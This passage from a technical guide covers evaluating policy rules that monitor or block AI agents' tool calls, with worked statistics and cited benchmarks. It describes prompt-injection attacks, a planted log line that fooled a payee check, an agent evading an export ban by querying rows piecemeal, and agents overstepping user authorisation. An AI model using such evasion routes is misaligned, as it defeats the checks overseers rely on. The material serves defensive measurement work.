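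Some of the agents in the 36 flagged benign runs might have asked for approval and finished their tasks had the rules been in force, but nobody reran the tasks to check. Kekatos and colleagues call the figure a proxy for how much enforcement would disrupt benign tasks. They consider rules that fire this often suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

### When the recording contains no approvals

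The researchers blame the high rate of false alarms mainly on the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, because the user sends only one message in each run, to state the task. A rule that allows transfers only after approval therefore flags every transfer, and a list of forbidden tool names would have produced the same results.

The 29.3% therefore shows how often a harmless task includes a risky type of action. A deployed agent that did ask for approval might trigger the same rules far less often.

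STAC allows several user messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must get the user's confirmation before they change anything. The user gave explicit permission before such a change in 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%). A company's own logs may look more like τ-bench than like AgentDojo. But τ-bench's approvals are in the chat text, and none of the 26 tools records them, so a team that exported only tool calls would lose them all.

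The benchmarks also lack timestamps. This didn't affect the results for the five rules, which accept an approval of any age, but the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One log tests a rule that requires consent within the 24 hours before data leaves the system. The rule allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours as a violation.

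A rule can raise fewer false alarms when the recording holds the facts it needs. The researchers replaced the general rule on bank transfers with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The share of benign banking runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, though this was a drop from 11 to 6 of only 25 runs. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Pooling 700 benign banking runs across models gave firmer evidence that the change reduces false alarms, as it removed 75 and added none.

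### Errors in the mapping

The researchers sorted tools into classes by searching their names for fragments such as "delete", "transfer" and "approve". An early list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also appear in "slack", so the mapping treated `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals. Each of the 595 calls to these tools suppressed every later rule in its run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 40.3 to 63.9% on the Slack tasks and from 61.6 to 70.2% on AgentDojo as a whole. The benign rate rose from 31.7 to 32.5%.

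Another mistake had the opposite effect, making agents that only read an account history appear to be moving money, because the word "transaction" matched `get_most_recent_transactions`. Excluding read-only tools produced the reported figures of 70.1% and 29.3%.

The rules hadn't changed in either case. The researchers ran the STAC test on MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly, an independent engine and their own program, and all four flagged the same number of chains. This is good evidence that the engines work, but all four read the same mapped log, so none could have revealed a misclassified tool.

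Even the corrected mapping is debatable. The researchers classified 54 tools by hand, and the name search gave the same class for 47 of them. Using the hand-made classes would raise detection to 79.9% and the benign rate to 43.9%. A team with a few dozen tools would be much safer writing the mapping by hand than guessing from names.

Replay can also test a rule against altered recordings, which in this case revealed a weakness that the original runs had not. The researchers added one line to each banking run that the payee rule had flagged. The line listed the attacker's account in the format of a genuine account entry. In 379 of 403 runs, the rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee. The researchers rewrote the rule to accept only payees that appear in the response to a lookup the agent had made, and the trick stopped working. On the unaltered recordings, both versions flagged the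 same number of attacks and benign runs, so those totals alone would not have shown that the rewritten rule was safer.

### Twelve fields for a trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recorded event carry twelve fields. The examples below apply them to the refund desk:

| Fields | Example at the refund desk | What a rule can test with them |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | 10:02:19, session s1 | Time limits and running totals |
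| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The service agent, `process_refund`, a payment | Who may do what |
| `object`, `recipient` | Order A-1042, the customer's account | Whether the payee matches the order |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The account number came from the order database, which the shop trusts | Whether an attacker could have planted a value |
| `approval_id` | The supervisor's approval of this refund | Whether a person agreed to this particular action |
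| `state_before`, `state_after` | Order unpaid, then refunded | Whether the action was still valid, and what it changed |

The benchmarks record the tool and the action, and some of their runs also identify the object or the recipient. They don't record clock times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, before-and-after states or trust labels. The researchers argue that all twelve fields are easy to record, because the software around the agent has them when it makes the call. They caution that a column for approvals stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

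The list has no field for an amount, so a shop that wants to replay recorded calls against a refund limit must also keep each call's arguments.

### When a late verdict matches a live one

Replay relies on a rule giving the same verdict today as it would have given at the time. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested this for an engine that compares each call with a database of a company's contacts, documents and access restrictions. The engine can block an agent from sharing a folder if one file inside is reserved for the personnel department, even when the file's name doesn't indicate the restriction. They ran the engine on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 runs, once after the runs had finished and once in a simulation of live checking, and the two verdicts matched on every call.

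The agreement is expected because the engine's verdict depends only on the call, its arguments and the session state, and the same inputs always produce the same verdict. The result should carry over to a refund limit if the log includes the amount, but not to a classifier whose score varies between runs or a rule that looks up a customer's status in a database that has changed since the call was recorded. The live checking was also simulated, so no agent had to react to a denial.

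Wu and Gong tested the engine with gaps in its database. It caught every violation when the data was complete, but only 51.6% on average when half of the entries were removed at random. It raised no false alarms at any level of missing data. By contrast, missing approvals made the rules of Kekatos and colleagues fire far too often. The effect depends on how the rule is written, because a rule that denies a call unless it finds an approval becomes stricter when records are missing, while a rule that denies a call when it finds a restriction becomes more lenient. In a replay on incomplete data, the second kind of rule flags too few calls, which can be mistaken for a good result.

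### Records that change while the agent is thinking

The data an agent relies on can change between when it reads a record and when it acts. An agent at the refund desk may read that an order has not been refunded and request a refund a few seconds later. The refund is still fine if the courier adds a delivery note in between, but if a colleague pays the refund first, the customer would get the money twice.

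*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares checks for this situation on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting a role. A version check blocks the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. A safety-condition check rechecks the facts that make the action acceptable, which for a refund would mean confirming that nobody has paid it yet. In both comparisons below, the researchers applied the actions to a test database.

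The replay ran 3,456 saved actions, proposed by three small open models, through each of the alternative checks. Without any check, 39.3% of the proposals led to an unsafe change. The version check and the safety-condition check both reduced this to zero. But in 31.5% of all cases, the version check stopped an action that would have been safe, which the safety-condition check never did.

A separate benchmark ran scripted actions on a PostgreSQL database, without a model. It tested each check against 1,600 harmless changes. The version check blocked the action in 80% of these cases, and the safety-condition check blocked it in none. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% doesn't estimate how often a real system would block harmless work. The safety-condition check can also miss hazards that its list of conditions doesn't cover. It let through all five such hazards that the researchers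 devised, such as deleting a file just after another record had started to depend on it.

To replay either check, a team needs the agent's request, the record as the agent read it, and the record as it stood when the action was due to run. The state fields in the twelve-field schema are meant to capture both versions of the record. The log should also keep the version number that the surrounding software received when it read the record, because the model may report the number incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues tested a version check that relied on the number the model had written into its proposal, and it allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of cases. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals.

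### What the log must keep

Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, can log much of what a replay needs. According to its *Decision Logs* documentation, each entry can hold the input to the rule, the decision, the revision of the rules in force and the time. Some rules call functions that may return different results each time, such as a request to another server. The entry can also store those results, and the documentation lists "decision replay" as one use for them. A team could apply the same idea to classifier rules by logging the score along with the verdict. It could then test a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.7 without running the classifier again.

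Logs can lose this information. If an entry is too large to upload, Open Policy Agent removes the stored answers and keeps the rest. If decisions arrive faster than the user's set limit, it discards whole entries. Both are more likely under heavy load or with large calls, so the missing data may not be a random sample.

Teams also discard log entries on purpose. One example in the documentation drops every allowed request to a particular service, which saves space because most requests are allowed. But those are the requests that a stricter draft rule could newly block. A shop that logged only denials could replay a lower refund limit and find no newly blocked refunds, because the log would contain none of the refunds it had paid.

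The log should also include failed calls. Without them, a replay could treat a failed order lookup as successful and allow a refund that the live rule would have denied. The test environment in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) records tool errors, empty results, retries and access denials as separate events, and keeps unalterable copies of the sources the agent read.

### How redaction can spoil a replay

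The arguments of a refund call may include a name, an account number and a note about why the customer is unhappy. Privacy is a good reason not to keep all of this, and logging standards take it into account. For example, OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, makes the messages that contain tool calls and their arguments opt-in in its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. A team that never changed the default settings may therefore have traces that include the model's word count but omit the amount refunded.

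Redaction can be more selective. Open Policy Agent can erase or overwrite chosen fields before it uploads a log entry, and the entry lists the changed fields. The team should compare that list with the fields its draft rule reads. Suppose the log replaces account numbers with "REDACTED". A rule that allows refunds only to the account that paid for the order will deny every refund if only the recipient's number is replaced. If both numbers are replaced, they will always match and the rule will never deny a refund. A rule that looks for card numbers in the free-text note will find nothing if those have been replaced too.

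CapFence's *Replayability* describes another approach, in which the log stores a hash of a call's contents and keeping the original is optional. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from data, and the same data always produces the same code. Comparing hashes can therefore confirm that two calls were identical, but it can't show whether a refund was above or below $500, because the hashes of 499 and 501 don't reflect the size of the numbers.

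One solution is to work out which data a rule needs before removing the personal data. The shop could keep the amount, replace each account number with a code that stays the same throughout the log, and record whether the recipient was the original payer. A history rule could then still detect a second refund to the same account. The codes also need protection, since anyone who can link them to customers can undo the redaction.

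This only works for rules that somebody anticipated. If the shop decides next spring to restrict refunds by delivery country, and nobody recorded the country before erasing the address, it can't test the draft on last autumn's calls. Keeping the full arguments for a limited period, with access for only a few people, lets the shop test unforeseen rules too, but only on calls from that period. If it deletes the originals after 30 days, the remaining calls may not include a holiday season.

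## Measuring false positives and blocked workflows

Monitor-only mode and replay both list the calls that a draft rule would have denied. Some of those denials would be correct, and others would block legitimate work. To judge the rule, a team has to find out how many of the denials are mistakes and how many customers those mistakes would affect.

### Four rates and their denominators

Suppose the agents at the refund desk make 100,000 calls in a month, 50 of which violate the shop's written policy. The draft rule would deny 45 of those 50 calls and 500 of the 99,950 legitimate ones.

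| Rate | Calculation | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Legitimate calls the rule would deny, divided by all legitimate calls | 500 / 99,950 = 0.5% |
| Recall | Violations the rule would deny, divided by all violations | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| Precision | Violations the rule would deny, divided by everything it would deny | 45 / 545 = 8.3% |
| Blocked-workflow rate | Legitimate workflows the rule would stop from completing, divided by all legitimate workflows | Call counts alone don't give it |

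At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 11 of every 12 denials would be mistakes. Legitimate calls outnumber violations by 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces more wrong denials than correct ones. If 5,000 of the 100,000 calls were violations, the same rule would deny 4,500 violations and 475 legitimate calls, for a precision of 90%. A precision figure from a test set full of attacks therefore doesn't apply to a shop where attacks are rare.

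The share of violations also depends on the agent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a system in which a language model turns the user's request into a plan of permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code checks each call against the plan. In AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, planted instructions compromised the undefended agent in 45.7% of attacked runs. In a small live pilot with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent followed them in none of 20 runs. If an organization moved to a safer model and a rule's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the rule's precision would fall, because there would be fewer violations to catch but the same number of legitimate actions flagged by mistake.

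Developers also use different denominators for the false-positive rate. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides by benign traces, which are complete runs of an agent, so one wrong denial among 20 calls makes the whole run a false positive. Others divide by calls, and the rate then depends on which calls they include. Suppose only 4,545 of the desk's 100,000 calls are refunds, and the draft rule can match only refunds. Its 500 mistakes are 0.5% of all legitimate calls but 11% of legitimate refunds, which is much closer to what customers would notice.

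OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, show how much the choice of denominator can change a denial rate. Codex normally works in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action that would leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions that needed review, which is 1.0% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions.

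### Deciding which denials were mistakes

Someone has to label the calls before anyone can calculate these rates. The labeller should understand the business process and preferably not be the person who wrote the rule. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which describes a gate that checks tool calls against trusted contracts, recommends independently reviewed labels for any study in production. Hiding the rule's decisions from the labeller and mixing allowed calls with the would-be blocks keep the rule from influencing the labels.

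Whoever labels the blocked calls needs a written standard, because an honest customer's request can still lead to a call that the policy forbids. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one set of benign episodes, it stopped 15,291 calls, of which 9,431 (61.7%) lacked the necessary authority or approval. *LEANGUARD* describes this as expected because the deployment was meant to be read-only. A reviewer who judged those calls by the user's intentions would count them as false positives, even though the policy required blocking them.

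A rule may correctly enforce a policy that doesn't suit the business. For example, the shop's policy might forbid refunds without a receipt number even though the desk has been paying them for years. Calls denied for this reason should have their own label, because an engineer can fix a rule that doesn't match the policy, but the policy's owner has to decide whether to change the policy itself.

The number of false positives can depend heavily on how they are defined. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents, counts a false block only when a denied call matches an action on a prepared list of authorised ones and the guard never allows it later. The guard Tool-Guard intervened in 32 benign episodes (2.6%), but none of these interventions met that definition. A call blocked in a benign episode may itself be unauthorised, or may only need a missing step,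 such as the customer's confirmation, before it can be allowed.

Shavit's rule for labelling attacks is precise enough for two people to apply in the same way. A call counts as malicious if it uses a function that the attack requires, comes after the agent has read the planted text, and doesn't appear with the same arguments in the attack-free run of the same task. If he can't find the planted text in a successful attack, he drops the timing condition. Some cases are still ambiguous. For example, one call labelled as an attack was an email search filtered by a sender whose address also fitted the user's task.

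People's past approvals are weak evidence that an action was legitimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A shop that labelled every approved refund as legitimate would therefore count some of the rule's correct denials as false positives. Trębacz and colleagues compared their reviewer with user-approved actions, so in some of the disagreements the reviewer may have been right and the user careless.

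Some calls can't be labelled. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three outcomes when checking a log against a policy: comply, violate, and undecidable from the record. If the log has no field for a supervisor's approval, nobody can tell from it whether a refund that required approval was legitimate. Suppose a labeller reads 200 would-be blocks and finds 150 mistakes, 30 correct denials and 20 undecidable cases. Precision is between 15% and 25%, depending on how many of the 20 were correct denials. Dropping them gives 17%, which looks more exact than it is. If two people label the same calls separately and often disagree, the written standard is probably too vague, and they should revise it before labelling the rest.

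Labels are most useful when they include a cause. In one of Shavit's tests, the audit flagged 73 calls in benign runs, and 32 of them only looked up the user's own data. Exempting such lookups reduced the share of benign tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2%, while the share of attacks that reached a harmful step stayed at 2.0%. Exempting web-page requests as well raised that attack share to 5.8%, because an agent can send data out inside a web address.

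### Finding the violations that a rule allowed

Labelling would-be blocks measures a rule's precision but not its recall. The five violations that the refund rule missed are among the 99,455 calls it would have allowed, and finding them requires reading some of those calls.

A simple random sample works badly when violations are this rare. If the shop labels 1,000 allowed calls at random, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of the five missed violations. Finding none rules out only rates above about 0.3%, so there could still be nearly 300 missed violations. The shop could then conclude only that recall is at least 13%, although the true figure is 90%.

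The shop can get a better estimate from a sample no larger than before by sampling only refunds. The policy covers nothing else, so order lookups can't break it. The allowed calls include 4,000 refunds. If a random sample of 1,000 of these contains one violation, the best estimate is four violations among all 4,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 19. That puts recall at about 92% and probably above 70%.

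Another approach is to collect known violations and count how many the rule catches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews actions so that users don't have to approve each one. To measure how often it misses violations, Anthropic gathered 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, a 95% interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 30%, and the collection excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

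Invented violations are easier to obtain in large numbers than real ones. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside the company, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous cases, and their reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. These figures depend heavily on how inventive the test writers were, so a team should report recall on real and invented violations separately.

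### From wrong calls to blocked workflows

If the false-positive rate is 0.5% per call and errors are independent, about 9.5% of 20-call workflows would have at least one call wrongly denied (1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095).

False positives usually cluster within workflows, so a given false-positive rate affects fewer workflows than it would if the errors were spread evenly. If 1,000 workflows make 20,000 calls and a rule wrongly blocks 100 of those calls, 10% of workflows are affected when each block falls in a different workflow. The share drops to 1% when each affected workflow has ten blocks, perhaps because an agent keeps retrying a refund that the rule will never allow.

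Shavit's results show this clustering. His full audit flagged 25.0% of benign calls. The benchmark runs are three to five calls long, so independent errors would have affected 58% to 76% of tasks, but the audit flagged only 40.4%. In *TACT-Bench*, Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked but intervened in only 2.6% of benign episodes, because almost all of its blocks were on attacks. The team has to group the log by session and count the affected workflows, because no formula converts a block rate per call into a share of workflows.

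Testers should also count wrongly blocked workflows by user and by business process. Suppose the 1,000 workflows consist of 900 order queries, 60 returns and 40 month-end supplier credits, and the rule wrongly denies calls in 20 of them. The overall rate is only 2%, but if all 20 are supplier credits, the rule affects half of that process. If 15 of the 20 belong to a single supplier, the shop may lose that supplier.

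### Delayed tasks and failed tasks

An agent can often re-plan after a denial or get a supervisor's approval ten minutes later, so the blocked-workflow rate should include only workflows that never finish. Delayed workflows need a separate count, preferably with the length of each delay and the staff time it required.

In Claude Code, a false positive usually leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in one session, the program stops and asks the user what to do, even if they are all false positives. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the task instead.

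After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In *TACT-Bench*, 91.7% of the episodes that Tool-Guard blocked still reached a safe resolution, compared with 64.6% for a checklist-based guard. A low number of interruptions isn't enough by itself. In the same benchmark, one defence interrupted only ten benign episodes (4.8%), compared with 15.5% for another, but all ten then failed.

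Some workflows would have failed without any rule. *AgentGuardian* (2026) keeps a separate rate for benign runs that fail because of a language model error, rather than counting them as false rejections. The adjustment can be large, since the undefended agent in Shavit's recordings completed only 67.1% of its benign tasks. Blocking a task the agent was about to get wrong does not deprive the user of a correct result, so the team needs the completion rate from before the trial as a baseline.

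A log from monitor-only mode shows which workflows contain a call that the rule would have wrongly blocked, but not how the agent would have reacted. If the rule looks only at the current call and workflows don't affect each other, the share of legitimate workflows with such a call is an upper bound on the blocked-workflow rate, and the true rate may be much lower. Shavit estimated that his full audit would reduce completed benign tasks from 67.1% to 49.1%, counting every task with a blocked call as failed. He warns that this probably exaggerates the loss, because agents can adapt. Other researchers ran a comparable defence live, one that limits the agent's tools in advance, and measured a completion rate of 69.7%.

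### How much data a low rate needs

If a trial of n independent legitimate calls produces no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is roughly 3/n, not zero. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no false positives when the true rate is p, to 5%. Solving for p gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent legitimate calls with no false positives. The rule must also be able to deny those calls, so 3,000 order lookups are no evidence about a refund limit.

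Many published zeros are weaker than they look:

- *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports no false positives among 267 benign calls in a seven-day deployment. The upper limit is 1.1%.
- *Parallax* (2026) reports none among 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, so the rate could be close to 6%.
- *ToolContractGate* has 900 test records, but they repeat 45 constructed cases, and only ten of its examples are safe. Ten calls without a false positive can't rule out a rate of 25%.

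*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms in a scan of 270 benign skills (add-on packages for agents). It gives an upper limit of 1.4% for the false-positive rate, slightly above the 1.1% from the rule of three because its interval is two-sided. It also cautions that the benign skills were an easy test, because the researchers had generated them to contain nothing malicious, whereas real skills often run other programs and contact the network for legitimate reasons.

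The rule of three assumes independent calls, but calls in the same workflow usually aren't independent. If a rule wrongly denies one call about an unusual order, it is more likely to deny the next call about that order too. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per workflow and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same workflow. With 20 calls per workflow and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The team would then need about 14,400 calls, or 720 workflows, to support the same claim as 3,000 independent calls. If the rule were always right or always wrong on all the calls in a workflow, ρ would be 1 and the team would need 3,000 workflows.

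A trial with no false positives provides no estimate of ρ, so the team has to assume a value or take one from an earlier rule that did make mistakes. If the trial has some false positives, the team can resample whole tasks instead of using the formula. Shavit resampled tasks with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the rates each time. In the test where his audit flagged 73 benign calls, or 26.5%, treating the calls as independent would give an interval of about 21% to 32%. Resampling by task gave 16% to 38%, which is twice as wide and corresponds to a design effect of about four. The formula can't produce a value that high for equal-length tasks of fewer than four calls. His tasks averaged fewer than four, so uneven task lengths presumably added to the effect.

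The trial window should cover at least one full cycle of each process that the rule could affect, including payroll runs, month-end closing and scheduled batch jobs, however many calls it includes. The refund desk makes 14,400 calls in less than five days, but a trial from the 10th to the 15th would include none of the supplier credits that agents issue at month-end, so it would not reveal that a rule blocked all of them. For yearly events, such as the returns after a holiday season, the team can replay last year's calls if it kept them, or write test cases by hand. *ToolContractGate* recommends using replay to measure detection and false blocks, then a shadow deployment to measure how often the rule would block calls and how much work reviewers would face.

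### Choosing a score threshold

Rules that rely on a classifier need a threshold, and moving it trades false positives against missed violations. AWS recommends this procedure for AgentCore:

1. Deploy the rule in log-only mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7.
2. Collect scores from days or weeks of production traffic. The `ConfidenceScore` metric shows how they are distributed.
3. If a labelled set of messages exists, calculate precision and recall at each candidate threshold. Otherwise, read samples with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and middling scores (0.4 to 0.7), and judge each message.
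4. Put the chosen threshold into the rule and switch it to enforcement.

The table uses invented figures for 10,000 messages, of which 100 are violent enough that the shop wants to block them.

| Threshold (invented data) | Violent messages denied | Harmless messages denied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 380 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 50% |

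The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lets through 15 more violent messages and avoids 300 wrong denials of harmless messages, or 20 for each violent message. Raising it again to 0.9 lets through another 30 violent messages and avoids only 70 more wrong denials, or about two for each. So 0.7 is the best of the three if missing a violent message does as much harm as between three and 20 wrong denials. A shop that considers a missed violent message 50 times as harmful as a wrong denial should choose 0.5.

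Step 3 can give a misleading precision if the labelled set isn't a random sample of the shop's traffic. Suppose the set contains 100 violent and 100 harmless messages. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would deny 80 violent messages and about one harmless one, for a precision of 99%, but its precision on the shop's real mix is 50%. If the labelled messages resemble real ones, the team can take recall and the false-positive rate from the labelled set, then recalculate precision using the share of violations in its own traffic.

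AWS's suggested score ranges also skip messages that score between 0.7 and 0.8, which are the ones a team choosing between those two thresholds most needs to read. Low scores may be missing too. AWS says in one place that the rule emits a score for every request, but it defines `ConfidenceScore` as the score for a matched log-only rule. If the metric covers only matches, a trial at 0.7 would record no scores below 0.7. The team should check this on the first day and, if necessary, run the trial with a much lower threshold.

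Raising a classifier's confidence threshold does not always reduce false positives. In the strictest configuration of *Parallax*, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, and a classifier caused 14 of these errors. It had labelled ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as attacks with a confidence of 1.00, so a higher threshold would not have helped. *Parallax* attributes these errors to the classifier's training on the text of malicious prompts rather than the contents of tool calls. The default configuration avoided them by sending such actions to a second evaluator that considers the context.

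Anthropic's classifier uses a similar sequence. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign calls. A slower second stage rechecks only the flagged calls. It reduced the false positive rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

### Rates on real and realistic traffic

The 0.4% is one of the few published false-positive rates from real agent work. Anthropic measured it on 10,000 tool calls that its own employees' agents had made in Claude Code, so it corresponds to about 40 wrong denials. Anthropic doesn't say who judged the calls to be benign, how many sessions they came from, or whether they include the file reads and project edits that Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. If those are included, the rate among calls that the classifier reviews would be higher. Anthropic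 has changed the classifier since then, so the figure may not describe the current version.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested an open-source firewall for tool calls on 500 benign calls sampled from what they call production-like workflows. The firewall blocked six (1.2%), all legitimate database queries that resembled a common attack because their conditions contained an OR, as in a search for orders that are late or lost. An agent that never writes such queries might have no false positives, but the firewall could block most of the work of a reporting agent that writes them all day. The researchers suggest exempting particular tools from the rule and keeping it in force for the rest.

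The firewall also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. Its precision across the two test sets combined was 89%. The same error rates would give a precision of about 4% at the refund desk's ratio of one violation to 2,000 legitimate calls.

| Source | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | 0.4% of benign calls blocked |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 720 reviewed actions in a snapshot of internal use | 1.0% denied, rightly or wrongly |
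| *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* | 267 benign calls in a seven-day deployment | None blocked |
| Yuan and colleagues | 500 production-like benign calls | 1.2% blocked |
| *Parallax* | 50 legitimate actions chosen for the test | None or 36% blocked, depending on configuration |
| Shavit | Recorded benign runs of 76 benchmark tasks | 40.4% of tasks flagged, 31.1% blocked |

The high figure in the last row and the 29.3% of benign runs that Kekatos and colleagues' general approval rules flagged both come from replaying benchmark tasks. They are rates per task, so they can't be compared directly with rates per call.

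Per-session figures from real use are even rarer. Gusto, a payroll software company, runs Claude Code in auto mode, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one denial. This figure alone doesn't support Anthropic's conclusion from it that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistakes or show how many interrupted tasks were finished.

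## Why the log may not predict what happens under enforcement

Even a perfectly labeled log only records how the agent behaves when nothing is blocked. In monitor-only mode, a tool call that the rules would block still returns its result, and the agent builds on that result. Under enforcement, the agent would get an error instead and choose its next step from there. Everything the agent does after the first would-be block in a workflow therefore follows from a result it would not have received under enforcement.

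The log usually predicts what would happen under enforcement up to the first would-be block. Until then, the agent has normally received the same instructions and tool results as it would have under enforcement, so the first denial would have come at the same place, apart from random variation in the model's output. The share of workflows with at least one would-be block is therefore a fair estimate of how often enforcement would block an action in a workflow. The number of denials and the number of failed workflows are much harder to estimate from the log.

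### One export and four continuations

Suppose a finance manager at the shop asks an agent for a list of customers whose refunds are late. The shop is testing a rule that forbids exporting whole tables of customer data:

```
10:00:04  list_tables()              ran
10:00:09  export_table("customers")  ran, would-be block
10:00:21  export_table("refunds")    ran, would-be block
10:00:40  send_report("finance")     ran
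```

The log contains two would-be blocks and a finished workflow. Enforcement would have stopped the first export, and the rest depends on the agent:

| After the first denial, the agent | Denials under enforcement | Does the manager get the list? | The logged count of two is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the export four times and reaches its call limit | 5 | No | Too low |
| Runs a permitted query for late refunds only | 1 | Yes | Too high |
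| Asks the manager, who agrees to a narrower query | 1 | Yes, but later | Too high |
| Gives up | 1 | No | Too high |

The log also lists one workflow as possibly blocked. That count is correct if the agent gives up or retries until it runs out of calls, but too high if the agent finds another route or asks the manager and gets an answer. If the agent runs overnight with nobody to answer, asking has the same result as giving up.

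The agent can also get around the rule by a permitted route. It might query the customer table a hundred rows at a time until it has every row. Enforcement would then produce one denial, but the whole table would still leave the database. A team that counted the two would-be blocks as two prevented exports would overestimate the rule's protection.

### What agents do after a real denial

Retries can account for most of the denials recorded under enforcement. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents in restricted environments. Under a strict security profile, 500 runs hit a block on network access and 283 hit a block on system privileges. The runs blocked on network access averaged 10.5 network denials each, while those blocked on system privileges averaged 1.4 privilege denials, so network access made up 90.5% of all denied operations. The paper attributes most of the network denials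 to agents that kept trying. In monitor-only mode, the first request would have succeeded, so agents would not have made many of the later ones.

*MENTOR* (2026) uses the term "stalling" for the extreme case, in which a rule blocks a call without offering guidance and the agent repeats it, or tries other blocked calls, until it has used up its budget. Agents can also make extra calls without repeating the blocked one exactly. In *AgentLTL* (2026), which warns the model when it blocks a call, models repeated the same call on the next turn in at most about 4% of cases for any type of rule. Blocking with a warning still added roughly six tool calls per run for one model and ten for another, because the models tried to repair the blocked calls and some repairs failed too. A team that searches its test logs only for identical calls would miss many of these extra calls.

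Many denials do little harm. The checklist-based guard in *TACT-Bench* wrongly blocked 322 authorised calls across 1,242 benign episodes. Of these, 175 went through later in the same episode, after the agent completed a missing step such as getting the customer's confirmation. The other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 episodes they fell in failed. The 322 wrong denials therefore correspond to about 100 failed tasks, some of which would have failed anyway.

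The number of would-be blocks in the log can match the number of blocks under enforcement without showing how many tasks will fail. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents that must register for approval before looking up drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs without enforcement, and the system blocked 40 requests in 15 runs with it. The denial message named the registration tool, the agents used it and tried again, and all 15 runs reached the correct answer, as they had without enforcement. The average run took 67.3 seconds with enforcement and 59.4 seconds without it.

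Enforcement can also help an agent complete a task correctly. Palumbo and colleagues tested three large commercial models on τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. On tasks where their rules had denied at least one call during four enforced runs, enforcement raised the success rate from 38.6% to 69.7% in the airline domain and from 74.0% to 82.3% in retail. The benchmark marks a task as failed if the database ends up in the wrong state, so an agent that cancels a ticket it shouldn't have cancelled usually fails. A monitor-only log would show that the agent finished, and a team that checked only for completion would conclude that enforcing the rule would disrupt a working workflow.

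Weaker models didn't benefit in the same way. *LEANGUARD* reports results on τ²-bench for five Qwen models, most small enough to run on a single computer. Their overall success rate fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% with a guard that didn't explain its denials. The two studies used different rules as well as different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model ability, but it does show that a team can't apply the same correction factor to every log.

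### How the wording of a denial changes the next step

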